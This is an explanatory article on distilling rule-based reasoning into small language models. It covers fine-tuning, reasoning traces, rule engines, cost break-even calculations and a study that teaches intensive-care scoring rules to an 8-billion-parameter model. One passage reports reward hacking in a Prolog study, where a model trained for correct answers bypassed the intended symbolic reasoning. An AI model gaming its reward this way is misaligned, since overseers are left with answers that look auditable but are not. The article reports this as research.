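# Distilling rule-based reasoning into small language models, and whether they can match larger ones

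## Rules, teachers, students and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that produces text one word or word piece at a time, using numbers learned from a large body of writing. The largest models can read a tax provision or a clinical scoring guideline and work out, step by step, how it applies to a particular person, but they are expensive to run and few organisations can host them on their own machines. Since 2022 researchers have tried to move part of that ability into much smaller models, called students, by training them on worked examples. The teacher that supplies these examples may be a larger model that writes out its reasoning or a program that runs the rules directly.

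Section 72(t) of the US Internal Revenue Code, for example, puts an additional 10% tax on money that a person takes out of a retirement account before the age of 59½. A woman of 45 who withdraws $8,000 from her individual retirement account, all of it taxable, owes $800 on top of her ordinary income tax. If she spends the money on her first home within 120 days, she owes nothing extra, because the same section exempts first-home purchases up to a lifetime limit of $10,000.

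A rule is a statement that if certain conditions hold, a certain conclusion or action follows. An exception is a rule that cancels or changes the result of another rule in stated circumstances.

Getting such cases right takes three abilities, and a model can have one without the others. The first is finding the right rule. A later paragraph of the section defines a first-time buyer as, roughly, anyone who has not owned a main home in the past two years, so a woman who sold a house three years ago still qualifies. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "first" will miss this. The second is applying the rule, which here means comparing 45 with 59½ and taking 10% of $8,000. The third, combining rules, is harder. If she withdraws $15,000 and spends $10,000 on the home and $5,000 on that year's university tuition, the basic rule gives $1,500, the home exception reduces it to $500, and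 a separate exception for higher-education costs removes the rest.

### Model size and fine-tuning

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Model names often include this count. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) explains that the "4b" in Gemma3:4b stands for about 4 billion. Size largely determines what hardware a model needs. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed to serve a 175-billion-parameter model at 350 gigabytes or more, or two bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 gigabytes, and storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts this to about 1.5 gigabytes.

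There is no agreed size limit for a "small" language model. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, set it at 10 billion parameters, while *Bridging the Reasoning Gap in Vietnamese with Small Language Models* (2026) gives 7 billion as the typical limit. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* instead counts a model as small if it fits into 8 gigabytes of memory after compression. Below, a small model has up to about 10 billion parameters, and sizes are given for larger models. T5 XXL, a Google model that features in several early results, is just over this limit at 11 billion.

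Fine-tuning means taking a model that already exists and training it further on examples of one task. Each example pairs an input with the wanted output, and the training procedure shifts the parameters so that the wanted output becomes more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, trains far fewer. A model's parameters sit mostly in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

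W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072, which is under 1% as many. Training changes only B and A. The number 16 is the rank, which the person running the training chooses. The trained B and A form a small add-on file called an adapter, and one base model can use different adapters for different rulebooks. However, BA can change W only in a restricted way, which is often but not always enough for a narrow task.

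### Reasoning traces and distillation

A training example can contain only an answer, or an answer with a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to it. For the woman with the $8,000, a trace might be: she is under 59½, so the 10% tax applies; she spent the money on a first home within 120 days; $8,000 is below the $10,000 limit; she owes no additional tax. In most work on traces, the student learns to write the steps before the answer, according to the survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

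Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The student can learn from the text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word piece. The probabilities carry more information because they include the alternatives that came close. Fu and colleagues used the probabilities from an OpenAI model. OpenAI released them for only the five most probable word pieces at each position, so Fu and colleagues set the rest to zero, reasoning that the top five usually covered nearly all the probability. When the teacher is a program that runs the rules, the student can learn only from its text.

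Teacher models make mistakes, so researchers commonly use rejection sampling, drawing several traces for each question and keeping those that pass a check, usually for a correct final answer. Fu and colleagues drew 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 maths questions and kept about 130,000, a little under half.

In-distribution test cases resemble the training cases, while out-of-distribution cases differ from them in a stated way, and the kind of difference matters. Fu and colleagues used a mild shift. They trained on one set of school maths problems and tested on three others, where the arithmetic was similar but the problems might be about dogs and cats instead of apples and bananas. For the tax rule, a harder shift would be to train only on withdrawals with one exception and test on withdrawals with two.

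### How the idea began

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model will write out its reasoning, without further training, if its prompt contains a few worked examples. With eight examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a new best score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. But the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than when they answered directly.

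That threshold has not lasted. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open models, none above 35 billion parameters. The top third by improvement gained about 69 points on GSM8K from step-by-step prompting. The researchers also examined 20 published comparisons of this kind and found that only four made the model reply with just the answer in the "direct answer" condition. In the other 16, the model was free to write out its reasoning first, which many models do even when the prompt forbids it. When the researchers began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, about one in five pairs of models switched order in which gained more. The original result is probably less affected by this problem than most, because Wei and colleagues showed their models sample answers without working, and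 in the newer GSM8K tests that kind of prompt nearly stopped the unrequested reasoning.

In 2022, several groups tested at almost the same time whether small models that could not pick up step-by-step reasoning from a prompt could learn it from training. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, had PaLM write reasoning traces for the GSM8K training questions. They put the correct answer in the prompt, which helped PaLM fix small mistakes, and discarded traces that still reached a wrong answer, leaving 5,337 of 6,725. T5 XXL scored 8.11% after training on answers alone and 21.99% after training on the traces, compared with 56.9% for PaLM. Using an external calculator for the arithmetic raised the trace-trained model's score to 38.21%, so arithmetic errors accounted for a good part of the remaining gap.

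Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, sampled many different traces for each question. On one set of simple arithmetic problems, a 6.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 33.33% with one trace per question to 53.33% with 64. Students of this size beat their 175-billion-parameter teacher on four tasks with fairly regular patterns, such as working out dates or tracking a coin through a series of flips. On GSM8K the same student scored 6.75%, barely better than one trained on answers alone.

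Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, split the work between two small models, one that breaks a problem into sub-questions and one that answers them. In their best-known result, a 774-million-parameter student given sub-questions by a large model at test time scored 21.08% on GSM8K, about the same as a 6-billion-parameter model (21.00%). With sub-questions from the small model instead, the student scored 17.89%, still higher than the 14.10% it scored when trained on human-written steps.

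Hsieh and colleagues trained a student model to produce the answer and the reasoning as separate tasks, so that it could later give the answer without writing any steps, though this leaves no steps to check. Their 770-million-parameter T5 beat PaLM at judging whether one passage follows from another, using 80% of the labelled training data, while the same T5 trained on labels alone fell short even with all of it. The comparison somewhat favours the student, because PaLM had only a handful of examples in its prompt.

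Fu and colleagues found that specialising their student models raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9 to 13 points, but the students lost most of their accuracy on BigBench Hard, a set of varied logic and language tasks. On BigBench Hard, an instruction-tuned T5 XXL fell from 41.8% to zero when it reasoned step by step, and from 47.4% to 19.6% when it answered directly.

| Work | Student | GSM8K without traces | GSM8K with traces | Larger model, prompted |
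|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magister and colleagues | T5 XXL, 11 billion | 8.11% | 21.99% | 56.9% |
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 6.14% | 6.75% | 40.26% |
| Shridhar and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 4.62% | 17.89% | 27.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | Flan-T5 XXL, 11 billion | 16.1% (before fine-tuning) | 27.1% | 63.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the students, prompts and number of traces differ, but the student did not come near the larger model in any of them. These problems also test only part of rule-based reasoning. A grade-school word problem contains everything needed to solve it, with no rulebook to search and no exceptions to apply.

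Small models have improved much since then. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo that scores 94.3 on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest far harder than GSM8K. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scores 94.2. VibeThinker-3B was trained on teachers' traces and by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the model's own attempts and the model learns from them. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) reports a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model that competes with models several times its size or larger.

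The progress is uneven, though. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that relies on recalled knowledge, VibeThinker-3B scores 70.2 and DeepSeek scores 82.4. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning compresses well into few parameters but broad factual knowledge does not. If they are right, a small model should be better at applying a rule it is given than at recalling one. This is still a hypothesis, and competition mathematics is quite different from applying a statute with many exceptions.

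### Three meanings of "match"

Claims that a small model matches a larger one can mean different things. The weakest is that the two get the same score on one test. VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 match in this sense, though Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the comparison scores come from separate reports and leaderboards. Nobody ran all the models under one set-up. Shridhar and colleagues also report a match of scores, 21.08% against 21.00%, which depended on help from a much larger model.

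In a stronger sense, a small model matches a larger one if it behaves the same way when the cases or the rules change. Magister and colleagues trained T5 XXL to join up the last letters of two words, then tested it on three and four. It got none right, while PaLM, given a few examples in its prompt, got 94.8% and 63.0%. The student did better with coin flips, scoring 86.7% on three flips against PaLM's 98.6%, but nobody could have predicted from its training score which of the two results to expect. Legislatures also amend rules. If Congress raised the $10,000 home limit to $20,000, a student that had learned the old figure from thousands of examples might go on using it, whereas a larger model with the new text in its prompt would at least have a chance of applying the change.

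The most demanding meaning of matching a larger model is that the small model's reasoning deserves as much trust. A correct answer is weak evidence of this. Ho and colleagues found reasoning errors in 27.6% of their teacher's correct answers on the date task, and those traces had passed the usual filter. Chen and colleagues note that a trace and the answer that follows it can also disagree. One direct measure is the step-error rate, the share of judged steps in a trace that contain a factual error. Suppose a student correctly concludes that the woman with the $8,000 owes no additional tax, but only because it wrongly takes her to be over 59½. A test that looks only at answers will count this as correct, and the same mistake would lead the student to tell a 45-year-old who spent her $8,000 on a car that she owes nothing either.

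## Choosing between a rule engine, a large model with the rules in its prompt, and a fine-tuned small model

An organisation with a rulebook and a stream of cases can automate the work by writing the rules as a program and running them in a rule engine, software that takes the facts of a case and works out what follows. It can also put the rules in the prompt of a large model, or fine-tune a small model on worked examples so that its parameters encode the rules. Training a model is rarely the first option to try.

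A language model can also be combined with a rule engine. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) describe thirteen ways to do this and measure several of them. They built the engine they tested, FrameX, and most of their test cases are synthetic, so their numbers probably overstate the hybrids' performance somewhat. They do list the situations in which a model alone did as well or better.

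### Running the rules as code

For the retirement-account tax described above, a program needs the woman's age, the taxable amount, and what she spent the money on and when. It returns the same answer for the same facts, costs almost nothing to run, and can print the rule it applied. But the facts usually arrive in a letter or a phone call, and someone has to extract them. The program also covers only the circumstances its programmers thought of. If nobody coded the tuition exception, it will overcharge the woman who withdrew $15,000 by $500.

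Handwritten rules do have gaps like this. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) cites a set of 57 rules for answering questions about photographs that gets only 77.5% right, and tests whether language models can write better ones. Each of nine models received an empty file, 100 solved examples and an hour to write a complete rule set in Answer Set Programming, a language in which the programmer states rules and exceptions and a solver derives the conclusions. The models could run the solver on the examples and revise their rules. The researchers then scored the finished rules on 200 new questions, and repeated the experiment with questions about computer-drawn shapes and with questions about short videos of colliding objects.

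On the photographs, three of the models wrote rules that scored between 92.8% and 98.8%, well above the handwritten set. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B also beat it, with 85.0% each, but GPT-5 scored only 41.8% and the other three scored zero. The table gives error rates across all the tests. Sizes marked with a tilde are outside estimates.

| Model that wrote the rules | Parameters | Questions failed | Failed because the rules gave no answer |
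|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ~150 billion | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ~400 billion | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 671 billion | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | ~1 trillion | 27.6% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | ~30 billion | 41.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 56.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 93.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 94.7% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 100% | 100% |

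Size explains only part of this. GPT-5 is probably the largest model in the table, yet it did far worse than the other three leading models. The 120-billion-parameter model ended every session after one or two commands without writing a single rule. It failed to use the tools, so we learn little about its reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B, the only small model here, rarely produced a file the solver could read.

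In many of the failures, the rules gave no answer. These failures are fairly benign because the system can pass the case to a person, whereas a wrong answer goes out unnoticed.

However, the experiment skipped the messy work of extracting facts from images, because the researchers supplied the contents of each image ready-made. They also supplied an answer key for the training examples, which an organisation has only if it kept good records of past decisions. Still, the result makes the rule-engine option much cheaper. An organisation can have a large model write rules for an hour, have an expert review them, and then run them without any model. In a smaller test, Handschuh and colleagues had a model draft rules for their engine five times, and all five drafts ended up passing every hidden test case.

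A model can read the text and leave the rules to an engine. In the pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call "Model as Sensor", the model extracts facts from a document with supporting quotations, and the engine accepts a fact only if it passes a check, for example that the quotation occurs in the document. Among six local models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter model sufficed when the engine applied the rules, but none sufficed when the model had to apply them itself. The checks can also reduce accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model extracted 45% of values correctly under a strict quotation check and 60% without the hybrid, because the check rejected correct values.

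### Putting the rules in a large model's prompt

Putting the rules in a large model's prompt takes the least work to set up and update, since changing a rule means editing a line or two of text.

Putting the rules in the prompt also works well for short rulebooks. Handschuh and colleagues gave a reasoning model invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions, with the rules in the prompt. It decided at least 58 of 60 cases correctly at each length up to 48 questions, but only 39 at 64 questions and 31 at 96. The researchers classed 45 of the 50 errors at those two lengths as unsafe. The hybrid got all 770 of its runs right.

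The same weakness appears when the model must find the right rules among many. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuleWorld, a benchmark built from 4.94 million invented rules, such as one under which entering a forest sets you on fire. Because the rules contradict common sense, a model cannot rely on what it already knows. Some questions need one rule, some need up to eight independent rules, and some need a chain of up to four steps in which each conclusion feeds the next.

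With 1,000 rules in the prompt, GPT-5.5 averaged 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 77.6%. Chains caused most of the errors. With the rules in plain English, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% on questions with several independent rules and 46.7% on chains. Yu and colleagues also gave three other models only the rules each question needed, and their scores rose to between 74% and 90%, depending on the model and on whether the rules were in English or logical notation. Finding the right rules therefore accounts for a good part of the difficulty, but these models sometimes misapplied rules even when they had only the ones they needed.

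A common remedy is retrieval, in which a search program picks the likeliest rules and puts only those in the prompt. It did not help Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 30.3% with all 1,000 rules in its prompt and 28.6% with the best of three search methods. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between abstract rules about "X" and questions about particular people. Letting the model search several times also worked poorly, and the better of two such systems scored 20.0% with 10,000 rules.

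I expect large models to do better on a real tax code, which has headings, cross-references and familiar vocabulary. Newer models have also come out since.

 That is a guess, though, and no one has run RuleWorld on the models released this autumn.

### Training a small model

The usual fine-tuned model carries the rules in its parameters, so it takes little compute to run but is awkward to update. To make updates easier, Yu and colleagues built DynaRule, which keeps the rules outside Qwen2.5-7B and trains the model to look them up. An encoder turns each rule into a list of numbers, and small trained adapters convert these into the format the model uses for its working memory. When the model needs another rule partway through an answer, it produces a special search marker, compares its current state with all the rules and swaps in the best matches.

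At 1,000 rules DynaRule averaged 89.4%, about 12 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison favours DynaRule, because Yu and colleagues trained it on RuleWorld questions but only prompted the large models. Its accuracy also falls as the number of rules grows. On an average that gives chains more weight, it dropped from 84.8% at 1,000 rules to 57.0% at 10,000, where it scored only 14% to 24% on four-step chains. DynaRule still scored 50.2% at 10,000 rules when every rule was new to it, with no retraining, which may be the most useful result for anyone whose rules change.

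Another approach is to train the small model to write a program for each case and let a solver do the deduction. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. They trained it on 1,750 grade-school word problems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and varied the prompt, the reward and the number of attempts.

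The most accurate combination solved 89.87% of 375 validation problems, but only 1.6% of its programs had a valid structure, meaning at least one rule defined in the program and one arithmetic constraint. The model had learned to reason in ordinary words and use Prolog to print the result. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking because the model was rewarded for correct answers without doing the symbolic reasoning they wanted. The combination with the most valid programs, 94.67%, solved only 66.93% of the problems.

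Mellgren and colleagues conclude that accuracy and auditability trade off against each other, but their results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. One combination, which rewarded structured programs and told the model to review its reasoning, solved 87.73% of the 375 problems, eight fewer than the most accurate combination, and 91.47% of its programs were valid. Some of its success may be luck, because it was one of 24 combinations compared on the same problems. A program that passes the structure test can also misstate the tax code, and Prolog guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the program.

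Prolog did not make up for the model's smaller size either. The best version scored 80.21% on the official test set, while a plain 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.6%.

Handschuh and colleagues leave training out of their catalogue, except partly in the pattern "Rules Teach the Model", where the rule engine supplies correct labels, examples and grades for a model to learn from. They have no measured results for this pattern. A study of organ-failure scoring, covered in the next section, uses this approach and answers the objection that a calculator would be enough.

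### What it costs

A fine-tuned model has a high fixed cost and almost no cost per case, while a hosted model is the reverse. The break-even number of cases per month is

N = (H + T/m) / c

where H is the monthly cost of hosting the small model, T is the cost of building it, m is the number of months it lasts before the rules change, and c is the price of one case on the hosted model.

To estimate c, suppose the rulebook is 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or word piece), the case is 1,000 tokens and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The price page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens for text the system has already stored, such as the rulebook. Each case then costs 0.2 cents for the rulebook, 0.8 cents for the case text and 4 cents for the output, or 5 cents in total.

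This estimate for the fine-tuned small model assumes that renting a suitable graphics processor costs $1 an hour, or $730 a month, and that building the model costs $12,000, or $1,000 a month if the model is used for a year. Nearly all of the $12,000 pays for people's time preparing examples and testing. The training run costs little by comparison. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists training for GPT-4.1 mini at $5 per million tokens, so 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100. OpenAI has closed that service to new users, so a newcomer would most likely fine-tune an open model.

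The fixed cost is then $1,730 a month, so at 5 cents a case the break-even is 34,600 cases a month, a little over 1,100 a day. The table repeats the calculation for two cheaper OpenAI models. The price of GPT-6 Luna comes from a slightly older OpenAI price list.

| Hosted model | Price per case | Break-even now | Break-even after a 13-fold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 cents | 34,600 a month | 450,000 a month |
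| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.3 cents | 133,000 a month | 1.7 million a month |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.07 cents | 2.5 million a month | 32 million a month |

The last column uses an estimate from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* by Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI. They found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, mostly because cheaper models catch up with older, expensive ones. List prices of the top models change much less. Fable 5.2, for example, costs only 20% less than Fable 5.1.

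If the price drops smoothly by a factor of 13 over the year, it averages 36% of the starting price. At that average, a small model built today breaks even against Fable 5.2 at about 96,000 cases a month, while one built a year from now needs 450,000.

The 13-fold figure may not apply to rulebooks, because Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured it on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would put next year's break-even between 173,000 and 346,000. Today's break-even drops to about 19,000 if the hosted model writes 2,000 tokens per case. If the cases can wait, the 50% discount for batch work in Anthropic's *Pricing* doubles the break-even. The calculation also omits the charge for storing the rulebook again whenever the stored copy expires, which would lower the break-even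 slightly.

The choice of hosted model matters more than any of this. If GPT-6 Luna is accurate enough for the task, a small model has to handle 2.5 million cases a month to pay for itself. That means generating about 940 tokens per second around the clock, and one processor might not keep up at busy hours. It makes sense to test the cheapest hosted models on a few hundred real cases before training anything.

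### When fine-tuning makes sense

A fine-tuned model can cost more when the rules change often, because each change can mean paying for the model again. If the rules change each quarter at $12,000 a time, the fixed cost rises to $4,730 a month and the break-even against Fable 5.2 rises from 34,600 cases to about 95,000. Fine-tuning therefore suits a tax table that changes every January better than a content policy that changes every few weeks.

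Fine-tuning a small model makes sense only for a large number of cases, probably more than 100,000 a month given how fast hosted models are getting cheaper, unless there is another reason to keep the work in-house.

Privacy is the most common reason to host a model in-house regardless of cost. Anthropic keeps data sent to its Fable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring, though eligible customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. A hospital that may not send patient records outside can't use another company's hosted model to process them, even if it would be cheaper. Hosting a model also protects against losing access to it. For example, Anthropic had to temporarily suspend access to Claude Fable 5.

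A language model is useful when the input is messy text. If the facts are in a database, a rule engine is cheaper and more accurate than any model. If the facts are in letters but the rules are clear-cut, it is probably better to have a small model only extract the facts and a rule engine apply the rules. Fine-tuning a small model to do the whole job makes most sense when applying the rules takes judgement, as with the small classifiers that apply a written content policy.

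Finally, there must be a way to check the answers. The trainer can then filter the teacher's traces and measure the student's error rate before anyone relies on the student. Once the student is in use, the system can send every answer that fails the check to a larger model or a person. Sending 5% of cases to Fable 5.2 at 5 cents each adds a quarter of a cent to the average cost per case. Handschuh and colleagues warn against using the student's own confidence to decide which cases to send.

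## Generating worked reasoning directly from the rules

When a rulebook is exact enough to run as a program, the program can generate the training examples. It works out the answer to each case and records the conditions it checked as a reasoning trace, so no larger model is needed to explain how the rules apply. This avoids a weakness of rejection sampling, which lets through traces that reach the right answer by a wrong step. But if the person who coded a rule misread it, every example that uses the rule repeats the mistake.

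### From a rule to a training example

Somebody first has to write each rule as a function, code that takes the facts of a case and returns a conclusion. For the retirement-account tax, that person has to decide questions the statute leaves open, such as what to return when the date of the house purchase is missing.

The trainer then runs the function on many cases, real or invented, and logs which conditions held. For the woman of 45 who spent $8,000 on her first home, this log, called the path, has three entries: under 59½, first home within 120 days, amount below $10,000. A template of fixed sentences with blanks turns each entry into a line of text and adds the answer at the end. The case, the path in words and the answer make up one training example.

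Trainers choose cases that cover every branch of the rules and limit how often the most common outcome appears. If 95 of every 100 withdrawals involve no exception, a student trained on a random sample could score 95% by always charging 10%, and would see too few exceptions to learn them. A decision tree with 20 yes/no questions has only 21 endpoints, so a few hundred cases can cover each one many times.

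The same program can also grade the student. If the student writes its steps in the template's format, a script can extract each number, rerun the rule on it and check whether the next line follows. This verifies every step as well as the final answer, without anyone having to read the traces.

### One patient, worked by hand

Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, generated worked reasoning directly from the rules of three scoring systems for intensive-care patients. The simplest is SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24, where higher is worse. The clotting score depends on the patient's lowest count over 24 hours of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot.

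| Lowest platelet count (thousands per microlitre) | Clotting score |
|---|---|
| 150 or more | 0 |
| 100 to 149 | 1 |
| 50 to 99 | 2 |
| 20 to 49 | 3 |
| Below 20 | 4 |

A count of 85 scores 2. One of the study's training examples is a 75-year-old man whose lowest count is 310, which scores 0. His other measurements are scored the same way. His doctors would not yet know the second day's values in the table below, so a model has to forecast them.

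| Organ system | First day | Points | Second day | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain (coma scale) | 11 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Circulation (mean blood pressure) | 55 | 1 | 65 | 1 |
| Lungs (oxygen ratio) | 200 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| Clotting (platelets) | 310 | 0 | 310 | 0 |
| Liver (bilirubin) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kidneys (urine, millilitres a day) | 1,095 | 0 | 150 | 4 |
| Total | | 5 | | 9 |

Now suppose his record has a diagnosis code for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Staniek and colleagues compiled a list of exceptions from the medical literature, one of which gives any patient with leukaemia or lymphoma a clotting score of 4, whatever the platelet count. This raises the man's first-day total from 5 to 9.

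The last step is Sepsis-3, a 2016 definition of sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that an infection can cause. A patient meets the study's version of it if

(SOFA on day two − SOFA on day one) ≥ 2, and doctors suspect an infection.

The man's score rises from 5 to 9 without the exception and from 9 to 13 with it. The rise is 4 either way because the lymphoma adds 4 points on both days. His doctors also suspect an infection, so the answer is yes.

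Another exception applies to patients on renal replacement therapy, such as dialysis, who get a kidney score of 4. If the man is on it, his kidney score is already 4 on the first day and can't rise, so his total is 13 on both days and he does not meet the definition. The study includes a version of this patient with lymphoma, liver disease and renal replacement therapy, who scores 15 on both days. His measurements are identical to those in the table, but the correct answer changes from sepsis to no sepsis.

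When an exception changes a score, the trace still gives the ordinary reason. In the version without exceptions, the template produces "Because the minimum Platelet count is 310.0 the coagulation SOFA is 0." In the version with exceptions, the score changes to 4, but the trace still attributes it to the healthy platelet count and never mentions the lymphoma that triggered the exception. The score is correct under the exception list, but a doctor reading the trace would think it was a mistake. If people are to check the traces, the templates need to name the exception.

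### Teaching the scores to an 8-billion-parameter model

Staniek and colleagues selected 44,858 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. They split the data by patient, so nobody appeared in both the training and test sets, and drew 15,000 training examples and 3,000 test cases. Each case lists the patient's age, sex and a day of measurements, such as blood pressure at a given hour, drawn from 131 variables.

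Staniek and colleagues trained the student, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using LoRA at rank 16. Training took 60 hours on one graphics processor, or about $60 at the rental price of $1 an hour assumed earlier. The rules don't appear in the training examples, so the student had to learn the thresholds from the cases.

The third scoring system, SAPS-II (the Simplified Acute Physiology Score), adds up points for age and a dozen or so measurements, then converts the total S into a probability of dying in hospital:

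logit = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × S + 0.9971 × ln(S + 1)

probability = e^logit / (1 + e^logit)

For a patient with 37 points, the logit is −1.409 and the probability is 19.6%. Anthropic's Claude wrote the code that turns these calculations into sentences, working from the researchers' code for Sepsis-3. A larger model was therefore involved, but the answers came from running the published formula.

Staniek and colleagues scored each step in two ways. Derivation correctness measures whether a step follows, under the rule, from what the model wrote just before it. Value correctness measures whether the number matches the one calculated from the patient's real measurements. If a model misreads a platelet count of 310 as 30 and gives 3 points, the derivation is correct but the value is wrong.

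They compared the student with several models that received the rules and one worked example in the prompt. The table gives the share of correct results for the main models, except in the last row, which gives an F1 score. This score combines the share of sepsis warnings that are correct with the share of sepsis cases caught. A perfect model scores 1.

| Measure | Tuned Llama 8B | Prompted Llama 8B | Prompted Llama 70B | Prompted Qwen3.6-27B |
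|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation, SAPS-II total | 1.000 | 0.532 | 0.322 | 0.222 |
| Derivation, SOFA total, first day | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.893 | 0.800 |
| Value, SAPS-II total | 0.993 | 0.077 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Value, SOFA total, first day | 0.979 | 0.111 | 0.236 | 0.441 |
| Value, SOFA total, second day | 0.203 | 0.117 | 0.176 | 0.219 |
| Sepsis prediction (F1) | 0.254 | 0.231 | 0.108 | 0.101 |

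The student model picked out the worst values from a day of measurements, scored them and added up the scores. It was almost never wrong on patients who were not in its training data.

The gap to the larger models is harder to interpret. Staniek and colleagues point out that they trained the student on 15,000 examples but gave the larger models only one. They did not try prompts with several examples or fine-tune the larger models. The scoring script also relies on answers following the template, so it may count a correct sum in the wrong format as an error. That might partly explain why, in the first row, the two bigger models did worse at adding up points than the 8-billion-parameter one.

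The SAPS-II prompt also seems to contain a mistake. Its list of age bands gives 16 points for ages 70 to 74, but its worked example gives a 70-year-old 15 points. All five prompted models in the main comparison read the patient's age correctly at least 90% of the time, yet none gave the right points for it more than 20% of the time. This probably made their SAPS-II values less accurate. It can't explain the derivation scores for the total, which depend only on whether the model correctly added up the points it had written.

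### Exceptions and unfamiliar codes

Staniek and colleagues also trained a student on data with the exceptions included. It got the first-day SOFA total right for 97.9% of patients, compared with 40.7% for the best prompted model. But the prompt didn't state the exceptions. The larger models saw one patient with kidney disease, lymphoma and renal replacement therapy, and had to infer other exceptions from it, such as that a dementia code sets the brain score to 2. No model of any size could do that reliably. A fair test would list the exceptions in the prompt, which the researchers say remains to be done.

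They then invented a simpler scheme to check whether the student had learned the pattern behind the exceptions or only memorised the codes. In this scheme, a diagnosis code from one of five disease groups raises the matching organ's score to 4. The training data had two or three codes from each group, and the test data added one new code per group. About 900 of the roughly 3,000 test cases had a new code, and derivation correctness for the SOFA totals was 1.000 on those cases.

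This was an easy test because a student model could get a perfect score using only the first letter of each code. In the scheme, every lung code begins with J, kidney with N, clotting with D, liver with K and heart with I. The test had no codes that begin with J but should not affect the lung score, such as the one for a common cold. Staniek and colleagues are careful to describe the result as generalisation within a scheme they constructed, not to new medical exceptions.

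A calculator can compute a SOFA score perfectly, but Staniek and colleagues justify training a language model to do it on the grounds that doctors disagree about which conditions should change the score, and by how much. They imagine a hospital where physicians correct the model's output for their own patients and the model learns from the corrections, without anyone writing the exceptions down. That is a reasonable use for a language model. However, they had no such corrections, so they simulated them by automatically applying a fixed list of codes, and a short program could do the same. Real corrections would be fewer and would sometimes contradict each other, and nobody has yet tested whether a student model can learn from them.

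### When the future has to be forecast

The student was much less accurate when it had to forecast the second day. It read the first day's lowest platelet count correctly 99.7% of the time but forecast the next day's correctly only 36.4% of the time. For urine output, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 13.3%. The student still applied the rules to its own forecasts almost perfectly, with a derivation correctness of 1.000 for the second-day total, but only about a fifth of those totals were right because the forecasts were often wrong.

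As a result, the student predicted sepsis poorly, with an F1 of 0.254, and caught 26% of the sepsis cases. F1 is a better measure than accuracy here because only 7.3% of the test patients met the definition of sepsis, so a model that always answered "no" would be 92.7% accurate but catch no cases. Training a separate forecasting model together with the student raised F1 to 0.309.

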